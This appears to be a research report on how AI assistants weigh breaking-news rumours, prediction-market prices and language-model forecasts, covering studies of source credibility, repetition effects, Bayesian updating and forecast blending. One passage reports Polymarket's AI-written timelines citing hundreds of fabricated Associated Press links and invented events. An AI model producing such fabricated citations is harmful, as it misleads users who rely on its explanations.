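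The content of a report can help show how reliable it is. Ahern and Sosyura, in *Rumor Has It*, studied press reports that one company was about to buy another. Of the 501 rumours they studied from 2000 to 2011, 167 led to an official offer within a year, according to Roush (2014) in *Rumors, accuracy and the M&A beat*. Accurate articles were more likely to name a price, discuss possible bidders and describe negotiations as advanced. Reports were more often accurate when the reporter was experienced and knew the industry, and less often when the wording was vague or the company was famous.

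That one-third success rate measures how often the reported deals later happened. If two companies really were in talks that later collapsed, the study counts the article as inaccurate, even though it was right about the talks. The percentage therefore doesn't carry over to breaking news, though the results on who gets stories right probably do.

To weigh other signs, an assistant has to ask whether the source would have said the same thing if the claim were false. Other reporters can check an account from a named witness who says what they saw and from where, unlike one that begins "My friend said that..." These studies give no figures for how much more reliable a report is when the witness is named, and a named witness can still be mistaken.

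Statements from officials with an interest in the answer are harder to judge. If a press office would deny a leader's illness whether or not the leader was ill, its denial is almost no evidence. Such statements can still persuade people. Zubiaga and colleagues describe a wartime study in which 69% of a group of students believed that losses at Pearl Harbor were worse than the government admitted. After President Roosevelt addressed the subject, 46% of a similar group believed this. The study did not test whether the official account was right. An interested official is more credible when a lie would soon be exposed. Trump had a strong motive to announce a success in Venezuela in January 2026, but Maduro could have disproved a false claim of capture by appearing on television.

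A second newsroom's report adds a lot of evidence if that newsroom has done its own reporting. In 2013 hackers used the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a highly trustworthy source, to announce that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. A reporter at another organisation who called the White House would have discovered the claim was false, but repeating the tweet would have added no evidence.

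News outlets very often repeat one another's reports. *The Production of Information in an Online World* (Cagé, Hervé and Viaud, 2017) covers everything the main French news outlets published online in 2013, some 2.5 million documents, grouped into 25,000 stories. Software checked each article for passages identical to those in earlier articles on the same story. Only 32.6% of the content was original. In a quarter of cases, a second outlet published the story less than four minutes after the first, which leaves little time to check anything.

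Much of the copied text came from news agencies, whose clients are entitled to use it. Excluding agency copy, only 3.4% of documents named the competitor they had copied. An assistant therefore can't count independent reports by looking for credits. It can compare wording and publication times, but this will miss rewritten articles. Cagé's software missed those too, so the true amount of copying was higher than measured.

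### False pictures of a true event

Most of these signs concern whether a particular item is genuine, not whether the event took place. On 3 January 2026 Trump announced that US forces had captured Maduro, and for several hours there was no official photograph. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* (2026) reports that people soon shared a picture of Maduro between two Drug Enforcement Administration agents, and then a series set on an airfield. Google's detection tool found the invisible watermark that its image generators add.

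According to PolitiFact, the open-source intelligence analyst Tal Hagin traced the best-known picture to an X user who described himself as an "AI video art enthusiast" and later said he had made it. One Facebook post of it was shared 14,000 times. Another image, of Maduro in white pyjamas on a military plane, had more than 4.6 million views, according to Euronews (2026). RNZ (2026) describes a photograph, supposedly of Maduro with a bag over his head, that showed the capture of Saddam Hussein in 2003. The monitoring company NewsGuard counted seven fabricated or misrepresented images and videos, with over 14 million views on X in under two days.

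Maduro was in custody. Trump later posted a photograph of him aboard a US warship, wearing a grey tracksuit that matched none of the fakes. An assistant that had spotted the watermark and concluded that the capture was a hoax would have been wrong. When people want pictures of a real event and none are available yet, others make fake ones, just as they do for events that never happened. After identifying a fake, an assistant should judge the event about as likely as it would have without the picture.

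The opposite mistake is to accept a picture as real because Google's tool finds no watermark. The tool looks for the watermark in images made with Google's products, so it can't rule out that a picture was generated with something else. Applying a filter or photographing the image on a screen can also make a watermark harder to find.

### Breaking news from the betting exchanges

Some of the false reports an assistant finds come from the exchanges themselves. Axios' *Prediction markets have a fake news problem* (2026) describes a Polymarket post claiming that Iran's government had "lost control" of Tehran. A communications blackout made independent reporting almost impossible at the time. Kalshi wrongly suggested that the United States and Denmark were in talks about buying Greenland, then deleted the post. A Kalshi spokesperson said the company rarely relies on inaccurate sources, and that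 a few mistakes among hundreds of posts are different from making up news for engagement.

In August 2026, Polymarket's main account posted that New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, would require identification at city-owned grocery stores. Popular Information's *The “truth machine” is lying to you* reports that the post was false, drew 19.6 million views and advertised a contract on whether a city-owned grocery store would open by the end of the year. In March, a New York Times review had found hundreds of false or misleading posts on Polymarket's accounts.

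*Polymarket Affiliates Are Spreading Misinformation on X* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026), from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, identifies at least eleven accounts that described themselves with words like "news" or "updates" and had links to Polymarket. X listed each one as a Polymarket affiliate, or the account mentioned working with the company. Together they got more than three times as many impressions as Polymarket's official account. They labelled old stories "BREAKING" and almost never gave the date of the event, the detail an assistant needs most.

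One of the accounts, NewsWire, averaged over 200 million impressions a month. Its post claiming that Trump was considering eliminating NASA got more than 20 million, although the actual proposal was for deep cuts. The Tow Center did not calculate what share of the accounts' posts were false, and the false claims were not necessarily connected to any bet. It is also unclear which accounts Polymarket paid. Separately, IBTimes UK's *Paid Influencers Faked Polymarket Jackpots on Copycat Websites* (2026) relays a Politico report that Polymarket's marketing chief paid people to promote its odds on X without labelling the posts as advertisements.

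A second Tow Center study is more directly relevant to assistants because it examines text shown on the same page as the price. Polymarket publishes AI-written timelines to explain why a contract's price moved. For Columbia Journalism Review's *Polymarket’s AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (2026), researchers downloaded more than 65,000 timeline entries from 152 markets with at least $1 million at stake. They found 353 links to supposed Associated Press stories, and the agency confirmed that none was authentic.

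One entry was a false report that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had announced a run for president. According to a later entry, whose link also didn't work, a fundraising shortfall had cut her price by 40%. The timelines also listed Governor Josh Shapiro as losing a re-election bid in July 2025 and winning it in September.

On 23 May a timeline entry credited the Financial Times with reporting that the United States and Iran had reached a deal. The newspaper had written that they were "edging closer" to one. The entry linked to a site in the pro-Russian Pravda network, which had rewritten the story to say that the deal was done. The timelines cited that network over a thousand times, and dozens of the links were labelled with the names of other outlets, such as Reuters.

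The 353 fake links are enough to rule out the timelines as evidence, though they do not give an error rate, because the researchers did not check every entry and fake links to one agency are only one kind of mistake. Polymarket itself labels the feature experimental. An assistant trying to explain a price jump may find a reason beside the price, attributed to a familiar newspaper. The software may have invented that reason even though the trades were real.

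### Bettors who want the story changed

On 10 March 2026 an Iranian missile exploded in a wooded area outside the Israeli city of Beit Shemesh, injuring nobody. Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported it in a short item. People had bet more than $14 million on a Polymarket contract about whether Iran would strike Israel that day. The contract's rules excluded missiles that Israel had intercepted, so those who had bet No stood to win if the explosion had come from falling debris.

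Fabian (2026), in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill*, reports that several strangers then wrote to ask for a correction. Someone circulated a forged email in which Fabian appeared to agree that Israel had intercepted the missile. A bettor offered another journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian to change the report. Fabian then received death threats, with details about his family and a countdown, from a man who said Fabian was about to cost him and others $900,000.

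Fabian left the report as it was and went to the police, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the threats frightened him enough to consider revising it. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved. Fabian worries that another journalist might accept the money. If one did, readers would probably see only a routine correction.

In another case, the source did change. Polymarket used a map from the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, to settle bets on the war in Ukraine. In November 2025 the map briefly showed a Russian advance in the town of Myrnohrad that hadn't happened. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that a bet on the town's capture paid out while the false advance was on the map. In its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), the institute called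 the edit unauthorised and apologised. Responsible Statecraft points out that the statement didn't mention betting. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove why someone made the edit.

### When the price and the report agree

Prices and reports are not independent, because an error in one can make an error in the other more likely. The hackers' tweet about Obama briefly wiped $130 billion off the stock market, according to Vosoughi and colleagues, so anyone who checked share prices would have seen a fall that seemed to confirm the report. Ahern and Sosyura found that the share prices of rumoured takeover targets rose too far and later fell back. Prices also influence reports, as when one bettor's purchases led to news stories about Matt Mahan's surge in California.

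A market price is most closely tied to a report when that report decides the payout. Traders in the Myrnohrad contract were betting on what the map would show. Once it showed an advance, a price near a dollar correctly forecast the payout, even though the advance hadn't happened. An assistant that saw the map and the price agree would have had only one false edit as evidence.

Comparing the times of trades and reports does not always reveal the link between them, because someone who plans to plant a false story will buy beforehand. The price then rises first, and the report seems to confirm it. The same pattern appears when an insider buys before an accurate report.

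An assistant should therefore count a matching price and report as one piece of evidence unless it can show they have separate origins. The risk is greatest when a lot of money depends on a small detail that few people can check, such as whether a missile was whole when it landed. It is much lower for an event like Maduro's capture, which many people could soon confirm. For Beit Shemesh, the best evidence was the footage Fabian cited that day. It showed an explosion too large for a fragment, and it was public before the bettors started writing to him.

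## Experiments on how models weigh conflicting sources

Tracing each report to its origin helps only if the language model then gives copies less weight. Many models give copies more weight, although some of the newest calculate the weights almost perfectly when the prompt explains how the reports are related.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open-weight models. Each model saw two tables about the same invented person, building or event. The tables disagreed on one detail, such as a nationality, and the model had to pick one answer. The researchers made 7,440 of these pairs and showed each in both orders, because models often favour an answer for its position. They also invented the sources (government agencies, newspapers, social media accounts and private individuals), so no model could rely on what it had learned about real ones.

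They recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer, and measured its preference between two sources as

preference = probability of answer A with sources named − probability of answer A without them

Suppose a model assigns answer A a probability of 50% when neither table has a source, and 62% when table A comes from a government agency and table B from a social media account. The model favours the agency by 12 percentage points. Subtracting the 50% baseline removes any preference for A unrelated to the source.

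All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". Overall, governments ranked first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media accounts last. Eleven models favoured both governments and newspapers over both individuals and social media accounts. This ranking is a sensible default for a dispute about a building's height, but it might also lead a model to favour a government press office's denial of a leader's illness over a newspaper's report. Models also gave more weight to newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, although prominence was a poor guide to accuracy in the rumours that Zubiaga and colleagues studied.

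A model's answer about which source is more credible does not reliably predict which one it will follow. In 139 of 195 comparisons, asking directly produced a stronger preference for the source the model followed, but in 38 it produced a preference for the other source.

The ranking may not carry over to forecasting either. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) found that small open models' forecasts moved by about the same amount whichever publisher an article named. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), however, reports that naming a source changes the weight of a message even when nothing authenticates the attribution. Where source names do affect a model's answer, fake Associated Press links like those in Polymarket's timelines might therefore influence it as much as real ones.

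None of Schuster's sources was a market price, so we don't know whether these models would treat a Polymarket quote like a newspaper or like an anonymous account. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that models given prices along with news mostly stayed near the market but gave less extreme probabilities.

### The effect of repetition

Schuster and colleagues next set one government table against two identical tables from social media, and measured how far the models' preference moved towards social media:

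| Evidence against the government's table | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| One user, with the same table twice | 30.0 points |
| Two users, named together above a single table | 6.2 points |

Two users might be independent witnesses, so the first shift is not necessarily a mistake. But a second copy from a single user adds no evidence, and it had nearly the same effect. When two users shared one table, the models went back to favouring the government. They were evidently responding more to the repeated text than to the number of users.

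Repetition can have a much larger effect than the source preference it overrides. Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, favoured governments over social media by only 3.4 points, and repetition shifted that preference by 33.2 points. Instructions to assess the sources' credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

Training worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B to give the same probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when it appeared once. They trained it on newspapers and individuals, then tested it on governments and social media accounts. Together with a prompt to consider the sources, this cut the repetition effect from 33.2 points to 7.2. When the government's table conflicted with an unsourced one, the effect fell from 45.9 points to 9.6, and the model kept 72.5%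 of its original preference for the government. However, the experiment used one small model and identical tables. Ordinary software could have deleted those duplicates, but news outlets often rewrite what they copy.

Rewording copies of a report can make models more likely to accept its claims. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested models on false claims about invented people, backed by reports from invented outlets. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of the claims when three outlets carried identical reports, and 100% when the wording differed. It took account of a note explaining that the reports were reprints of one wire story, but two small models, phi4 and Llama 3.2, ignored the note. Gemini Flash was inconsistent. With the note, it accepted 79% of the claims backed by three copies but only 20% of those backed by ten.

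Even a perfect reader could not always get the probability right without knowing where the reports came from. Suppose a claim starts at 50%, and two reports that are each right 80% of the time support it. The probability should rise to 80% if one report is a copy of the other, and to 94% if they are independent. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no rule based only on the reports' content can be correct in both cases, because the content is the same. The search tool therefore has to give the model the source of each report.

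Many reports are only partly independent of each other. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tests how models weigh such reports. Two sources each issue three reports on a hidden fact, and each report has a 65% chance of being right. A source's reports can be independent, identical or at one of two levels in between. The prompt states all the probabilities, so a model can use Bayes' rule to calculate the exact answer even when the reports are partly dependent.

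At the weaker of the two middle levels, three agreeing reports from one source should count as 1.70 independent reports, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both weighted them that way. Claude Haiku 5.5 counted them as 2.64, and it counted three exact copies as 2.9 reports instead of one. GPT-6 Luna counted them as only 0.67 because its answers stayed too close to the prior. Opus and Sol used some reasoning and the other two used none, which may explain much of the difference.

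The researchers also told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. When a source's reports were independent, Opus and Sol followed the instruction almost exactly and discarded good evidence, which worsened their expected Brier score by 0.044, from about 0.13 to 0.18. The same instruction helped Haiku when the reports were copies and hurt it when they were independent. An assistant should therefore apply this rule to stories it has traced to a single origin, but not to reports from a news agency that has interviewed three separate witnesses.

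### Conflicts that the answer leaves out

Forcing a model to choose between two answers may exaggerate how readily it favors one. Schuster and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a third option, "Can't be answered", which is the right answer when two equally plausible tables disagree and neither has a source. Seven of the 13 models gave this option less than 4% probability. The highest probability was 59%, from Qwen2.5-32B, and it fell to 46% when the tables had sources. Naming the sources made little difference for most models.

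Models usually detect when documents disagree. The models tested in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) detected conflicts over 89.8% of the time and identified which side each document took over 76.2% of the time. They seem to fail later, when selecting what to tell the user.

Training can improve a model's decisions about when to refuse. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained four open models to write a verdict on each document and classify the conflict before answering. They tested models on 736 questions, most of them with real web pages, and scored refusals on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both unnecessary refusals and missed ones. The trained models all scored at least 0.826, compared with at most 0.429 for untrained models.

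To measure how often an answer passes over a conflict, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, split each answer into single claims. A model then labels every document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. A claim is contested if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it, and the first score is the share of claims that are contested. The second is the average, over all claims, of

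contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

Lower values are better for both. A document counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it, so documents on both sides can support a sentence that states a rule and its exceptions.

Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B contradictory web pages on 100 topics and asked for a short report on each topic. Between 50% and 56% of the claims in the reports were contested. Detailed instructions to hedge, attribute information and point out conflicts lowered the share of contested claims only from 51.3% to 50.2% for GPT-5.4 Mini, and raised it from 53.9% to 55.8% for Qwen3-32B.

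The software may split a balanced sentence, such as "One agency reports that the leader is dead, and another that the leader is alive", into two contested claims, so this result does not mean that the models hid half of the conflicts. Liu and colleagues suspect that this splitting is why the detailed instructions did not help more.

The scores also treat all documents as equally reliable, which would be a serious problem during a rumour. Suppose an assistant had found the Associated Press photograph of Trump on 30 August 2025 and nine posts saying that he was dead. One document would support "Trump is alive" and nine would contradict it, for a score of 0.9. The false answer, "Trump is dead", would get a much better score of 0.1.

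Conflict labels can still help a model reconsider its answer. On a quiz about common misconceptions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0% when Liu and colleagues reported the conflicts back to it. But one model abandoned a correct answer about chewing gum in Singapore because most of the documents were misleading.

### Memory against documents

Invented facts leave a model with nothing to remember. In a real crisis it often has relevant knowledge, which may be correct or out of date. *ClashEval* (2024) measured how older models behaved when a document contradicted the answer they would have given without it:

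| Model | Followed a wrong document when its own answer was right | Kept its own wrong answer when the document was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 5.7% |

These models rarely held on to a mistake, but they often gave up a correct answer.

Whether a model follows its memory or the documents it is given depends heavily on the documents. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares earlier experiments that seem to contradict one another. Models kept their remembered answer 47% of the time when researchers had only swapped one name for another in a passage. They followed the text 96% of the time when it argued fluently for a different answer, and they relied on memory less than 3.6% of the time when given 50 to 100 passages. Plausible text to the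 contrary also reduced the accuracy of a newer model, GPT-5.2, from 89.2% to 33.7% on questions that called for its own knowledge.

Misleading context can easily change a model's answer, even one it otherwise gives every time. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) picked 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. After they added misleading context, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. In further tests, the model first read answers from several other AI agents. Its accuracy fell as more of them gave the same wrong answer, but improved markedly if just one gave the right answer. This is a good reason for a search tool to keep a dissenting report in its results. Asking the models to reconsider their answers nearly always helped, but asking them to reason step by step before answering sometimes made their answers worse.

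Xu and colleagues used only facts that do not change, so a model did best by relying on its prior knowledge. Breaking news often requires a model to accept new information instead. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) found that documents influence models least on facts that change over time, such as the name of a country's leader. A model may therefore be least likely to accept a correction on the subjects where its memory is most likely to be out of date.

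A model can have the current document and still answer incorrectly. In one test in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), the prompt contained both an old and a new statement of the same fact, and the model gave the new one in only 11 of 74 cases (14.9%). It correctly answered all 26 questions that had no older, conflicting statement. The 74 updates were synthetic, so they may also have conflicted with what the model learned in training. *BlindToChange* (2026), reviewing earlier work, describes a similar pattern in which outdated documents lower accuracy even when the search also finds current ones.

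Starting a prompt with a date can help a model give the newest answer it has learned. The four open models in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) sometimes gave an outdated answer even though they had also learned the newer one. In those cases, adding a date made them give the newer answer 61% to 81% of the time. A date cannot help with events after the knowledge cutoff, and neither a date nor what a model has learned will necessarily stop it from accepting a false premise in the user's question.

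### Do models move too far?

To update correctly, a model has to judge how strong each piece of evidence is and then do the arithmetic. Models are much better at the arithmetic. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested the arithmetic by having models identify invented proteins from laboratory results. The prompt gave the prior and all the information needed to calculate the likelihoods. Models that had to answer immediately were badly wrong, but recent ones came very close to the exact probabilities when they could reason first. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results from simulations it had never run, but it solved the problem once it could run code.

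A model can calculate correctly from its estimates and still reach a bad conclusion if it misjudges the evidence. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude gave probabilities that roughly followed from their own priors and likelihoods. But in another of the paper's tests, 99% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 96% of Claude's were infinite. An infinite ratio means the model assigned zero probability to the evidence appearing if the claim were false, so a single report would raise the claim's probability to 100%.

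Tests in which a model must judge the strength of evidence itself are more relevant than tests that supply likelihood ratios, because nobody gives an assistant a likelihood ratio for a viral post. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) showed models real biology results one at a time and asked after each how likely a related hypothesis was to be true. They then summarised, as a slope, how the models' changes in log-odds compared with how often the hypotheses turned out to be true. A slope of 1 means the changes were the right size, and a slope of 0.5 means they were twice as large as they should have been, so a model that moved from 50% to 90% should have stopped at 75%.

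Every model had a slope below 1. The lowest was 0.13, for a Qwen3 model that answered without reasoning. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did better but still overreacted, and their Brier scores were not significantly better than the score for always answering 50%. The highest slope, 0.89, came from a version of Qwen3 that the researchers had trained to minimise its Brier score. Laboratory results are very different from news reports, and half of the hypotheses were true, whereas far fewer death rumours are true. Still, judging unlabelled evidence is closer to an assistant's task than working from probabilities given in the prompt.

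In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models changed their beliefs most after the first result, which seemed to override most of what they had believed before. Later changes were closer to the right size. If the same thing happens with news, an assistant's first search result could override a prior of 1 in 1,000.

The order of the evidence also affects a model's answer, though under Bayes' rule it should not. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models decided whether to convict a defendant. Conviction rates fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence, even when the models had instructions to follow Bayes' rule. Which report an assistant reads first often depends on its search tool's ranking.

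Models can also update too little, as GPT-6 Luna did. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models playing games updated in a roughly Bayesian way at first, but their updates became smaller and less accurate as play went on. Someone who follows a crisis in one long conversation might therefore get answers that respond less and less to new reports.

Starting a new conversation can make a model's forecasts inconsistent with its earlier ones. When Filbry and colleagues asked about related future events in separate conversations, nearly every model gave contradictory probabilities in more than half of the scenarios. For example, a model might give a leader a higher chance of leaving office by June than by December. Asking for all the probabilities in one conversation cut the rate of contradictions to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for a Gemma 4 model.

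There is less evidence on how models update on actual news. Expert forecasters tend to adjust their forecasts often and by small amounts. In preliminary tests reported in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), models made larger adjustments after reading opposing articles. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that adding recent news improved some forecasts and made others worse, partly because the models anchored on rumours.

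## Experiments that combine model forecasts with market prices

A model that forecasts worse than a market can still improve the market's forecasts if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two events both happen. The market gave them chances of 90% and 50%, and a model gave them 50% and 80%. The market's Brier score is 0.130 and the model's is 0.145. Averaging the two forecasts gives 70% and 65%, which scores 0.106, better than either. The average is worse than the market's forecast for the first event, but it improves the second by more, because squaring gives large errors disproportionate weight.

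### How far to move towards the model

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, worked out the best weight for each forecast. Let *g* be the market's probability, *f* the model's, and *y* the outcome, coded 1 or 0. The combined forecast is

*g* + λ(*f* − *g*)

where λ is the weight on the model's disagreement with the market. At λ = 0 the market price stands, and at λ = 1 the model's forecast replaces it. The market's error is *g* − *y*, so the combined forecast's error is (*g* − *y*) + λ(*f* − *g*). Squaring that and averaging over many questions gives the combined Brier score:

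market's Brier score + 2λ*M* + λ²*A*

Here *M* is the average of (*f* − *g*)(*g* − *y*), and *A* is the average of (*f* − *g*)². The score is lowest when

λ = −*M* / *A*

and at that point it is *M*²/*A* below the market's own score.

*A* measures only how much the model and the market disagree, while *M* shows whether the disagreement is useful. *M* is negative if the model tends to be lower than the market when the market is too high, and higher when the market is too low. Moving towards the model then improves the forecast. If *M* is zero, the disagreements are unrelated to the market's errors, and the best weight is zero even if the disagreements are large. If *M* is positive, the best weight is negative, and the combined forecast should move away from the model. In the example above, *M* is −0.055 and *A* is 0.125, so the best weight is 0.44.

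Setting λ to 1 gives the model's own Brier score, which is the market's plus 2*M* + *A*. The model is therefore a worse forecaster than the market whenever its best weight is below one half, but blending it with the market at that weight still improves on the market alone unless the weight is exactly zero. A slightly more accurate model that repeats the market's mistakes can be less useful than a weaker one that doesn't. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) similarly found that, on 113 tournament questions, the best teams of models had accurate members whose errors differed.

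### A test on 4,974 questions

Nobody knows *M* and *A* in advance, so Tiwari and colleagues estimated the weights from questions that had already been settled, moving forward through time. They used 4,974 yes-or-no questions, each with an outside forecast. The forecasts came from Polymarket for 1,904 questions, Manifold for 1,037, crowds of human forecasters for 1,513, and statistical methods for the other 520, which covered subjects such as economic data. Each source had its own weights, which the method pulled towards the overall weights when the source had few settled questions.

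| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Outside forecast, corrected for calibration | 0.0757 |
| Best single model | 0.0946 |
| Best mix of the four models alone | 0.0873 |
| Outside forecast combined with the models | 0.0732 |

The best single model had a Brier score 24.94% higher (worse) than the outside forecast's, yet adding the models improved that forecast by 3.35% (margin of error 1.80% to 4.90%). The combined forecast also included a correction for calibration, so the measured gain excludes improvement that was possible without the models. More elaborate methods that varied the weights by question did about as well.

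However, the gain on Polymarket was only 0.0004, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gain on Manifold, where people bet play money, was 0.0037. An assistant answering questions about a crisis is much more likely to find a price from Polymarket than from Manifold, so its gain would probably be smaller than the overall figure of 3.35%. The data did not include Kalshi.

Tiwari and colleagues also ranked the market and crowd questions by participation, measured by trading volume, number of traders or crowd size. The third column below uses each group's weight to combine a market price of 70% with a model forecast of 55%.

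| Participation | Weight on the models | Combined forecast | Brier gain in a simpler test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0.20 | 67.0% | 0.0020 |
| Second quarter | 0.15 | 67.8% | 0.0013 |
| Third quarter | 0.08 | 68.7% | 0.0007 |
| Highest quarter | 0.03 | 69.6% | 0.0001 |

A 15-point disagreement therefore moves the forecast by three points in the quietest group, where the market or crowd still gets four-fifths of the weight, and by less than half a point in the busiest. The example assumes that all four models forecast 55%, because each weight is their combined total.

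The likely explanation is that a large crowd has already used most of what a model knows. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) shows that a model has more to add when the human forecast is noisier. But Tiwari and colleagues did not assign traders to markets at random, and they ranked participation separately within each source. A market ranked as busy on Manifold might have less participation than one ranked as quiet on Polymarket, so an assistant can't use a market's volume to find the right weight in this table.

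There are other reasons for caution. The four models, two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss and two of Meta's Llama, were small and dated by the standards of 2026. They could not search for information and saw only the question, its resolution rules and the date. They also forecast events that were already over, although the researchers required each model's knowledge cutoff to fall at least 31 days before the forecast date. In a separate test on 1,173 later questions, the gain was similar, at 0.0023, but the margin of error included zero. The researchers estimated that a conclusive test would have needed nearly twice as many separate events.

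The models' stated confidence was no better than chance at identifying the questions on which they would beat the outside forecast, so it is a poor basis for weighting their forecasts. A method based on each model's past results identified these questions better, scoring 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Showing the model the price first

Tiwari and colleagues then repeated the experiment after telling the models the outside forecast. The models' own forecasts improved, with their Brier score falling from 0.102 to 0.098. But the most they could improve the outside forecast when combined with it fell by 53%, from 0.0015 to 0.0007. The average gap between the two forecasts also shrank, from 12.6 points to 7.2. The models probably added less because they had moved towards the outside forecast, which was already in the combination, though the researchers could not rule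 out other causes.

An assistant can easily make this mistake, because a search about a crisis may return the market's price or a news story that quotes it. To keep the model's forecast separate, the software would have to block market pages and news articles that quote odds, ask the model for a forecast, and only then combine that forecast with the market price.

Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Future Language*, instead gave the model the price at the start. They used 856 Kalshi contracts on whether a company would say a particular word in its next earnings call. A week before each call, GPT-5.1 received the previous call's transcript, up to 100 news items and the current price. When the price was just another item in the prompt, the model's Brier score was 0.167. When the model was instructed to start from the price and adjust for the evidence, its score improved to 0.147,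 but the price alone did better, at 0.140.

The researchers then averaged the price and the adjusted forecast, with weights of 70% and 30%. If the price is 70% and the model's forecast after seeing the price is 60%, the average is 67%. This average scored 0.1392, against 0.1402 for the price alone. (One sentence in the paper gives the market's score as 0.1441, but two of its tables give 0.1402.) The improvement is under 1%, the paper gives no margin of error for it, and the contracts covered only 70 earnings calls. One author works for Kalshi.

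The disagreements are more informative than the average. In 70 cases the model and the market were on opposite sides of 50%, and the market's forecast was closer to the outcome in 42 of them. The model did better in 22 of the 38 cases with a price between 50 and 70 cents. Above 70 cents, the market did better in 13 of 14 cases.

### Models that search the news

Experiments in which the model can read the news are a better guide to breaking events. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten copies of a model separately search the news and make a forecast. A supervising model then looks up the facts they disagree on. Because the models' forecasts tend to be too close to 50%, a formula moves the final probability further from it.

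On 1,610 questions drawn from 322 actively traded markets, the market price had a Brier score of 0.111 and the system scored 0.126. Combining them lowered the score to 0.106. The best weights were 67% on the market and 33% on the system, although the margin of error for the system's weight ran from 12% to 47%. With a market at 70% and a model at 55%, a 33% weight on the model gives a combined forecast of 65%, a much bigger move from the market price than Tiwari's weights would produce. Search is probably the main reason for the larger weight. The questions also differed, since Alur and colleagues left out sports and other subjects they considered less useful to decision-makers.

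Alur and colleagues also ran a live test in August 2025, with the main prediction market sites blocked. On the 64 markets that closed in time, the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, while the market scored 0.111 (lower is better). The difference between the system with search and the market is too small to be meaningful with 64 questions. Search made a much larger difference, and without it the system did worse than someone answering 50% every time.

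On an easier set of 76 questions, the best combination gave 87% of the weight to the system, and including the market made the result slightly worse. The system may already have been given the market price in this comparison, because its score, 0.075, equals the score reported elsewhere in the paper for a version that had. If so, its forecast already included the market's information, and the result is not a reason to ignore prices.

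More recent results favour the market. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) collected search results for 150 Kalshi and Polymarket questions in September 2026, while the outcomes were still unknown, and gave them to four recent models without the market prices. At the last forecast before each event, the models scored between 0.217 and 0.244 and the market scored 0.176, where lower is better. GPT-6.1 Sol, which came out later, scored 0.208. Blending model forecasts with the market price, with most of the weight on the market, did slightly worse than using the market price alone.

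Tao and colleagues had a model examine the forecasts that did worst relative to the market. It attributed the errors to missing information nearly three times as often as to misreading the information available. For example, every search service returned projections that an album would sell at most 46,000 copies in its first week. Traders put the chance of more than 50,000 at 99%, and the album sold 61,000. The traders may have been watching sales trackers that ordinary searches do not reach.

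Some models also misread the evidence. One contract required more than 225 ships to pass through the Panama Canal in a week. All the models read that the canal's limits allowed at most 226, but three still put the chance at 43% to 60%, while the market price implied 6%.

The two studies do not necessarily conflict. The Bridgewater system could choose its own searches and made forecasts from ten of them for each question, whereas the models in the newer study read a fixed set of results and forecast once. More than half of the newer study's forecasts were about sports results, where the models nearly matched the market and could add little to it. Still, adding forecasts from a newer model with a search tool may not improve on a good market price.

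### Do models simply copy the price?

Showing a model the crowd's forecast usually makes its own forecasts more accurate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which seeing the median human forecast improved models' accuracy by 17% to 28%. Comparing the models' updated forecasts with the human median itself is more informative.

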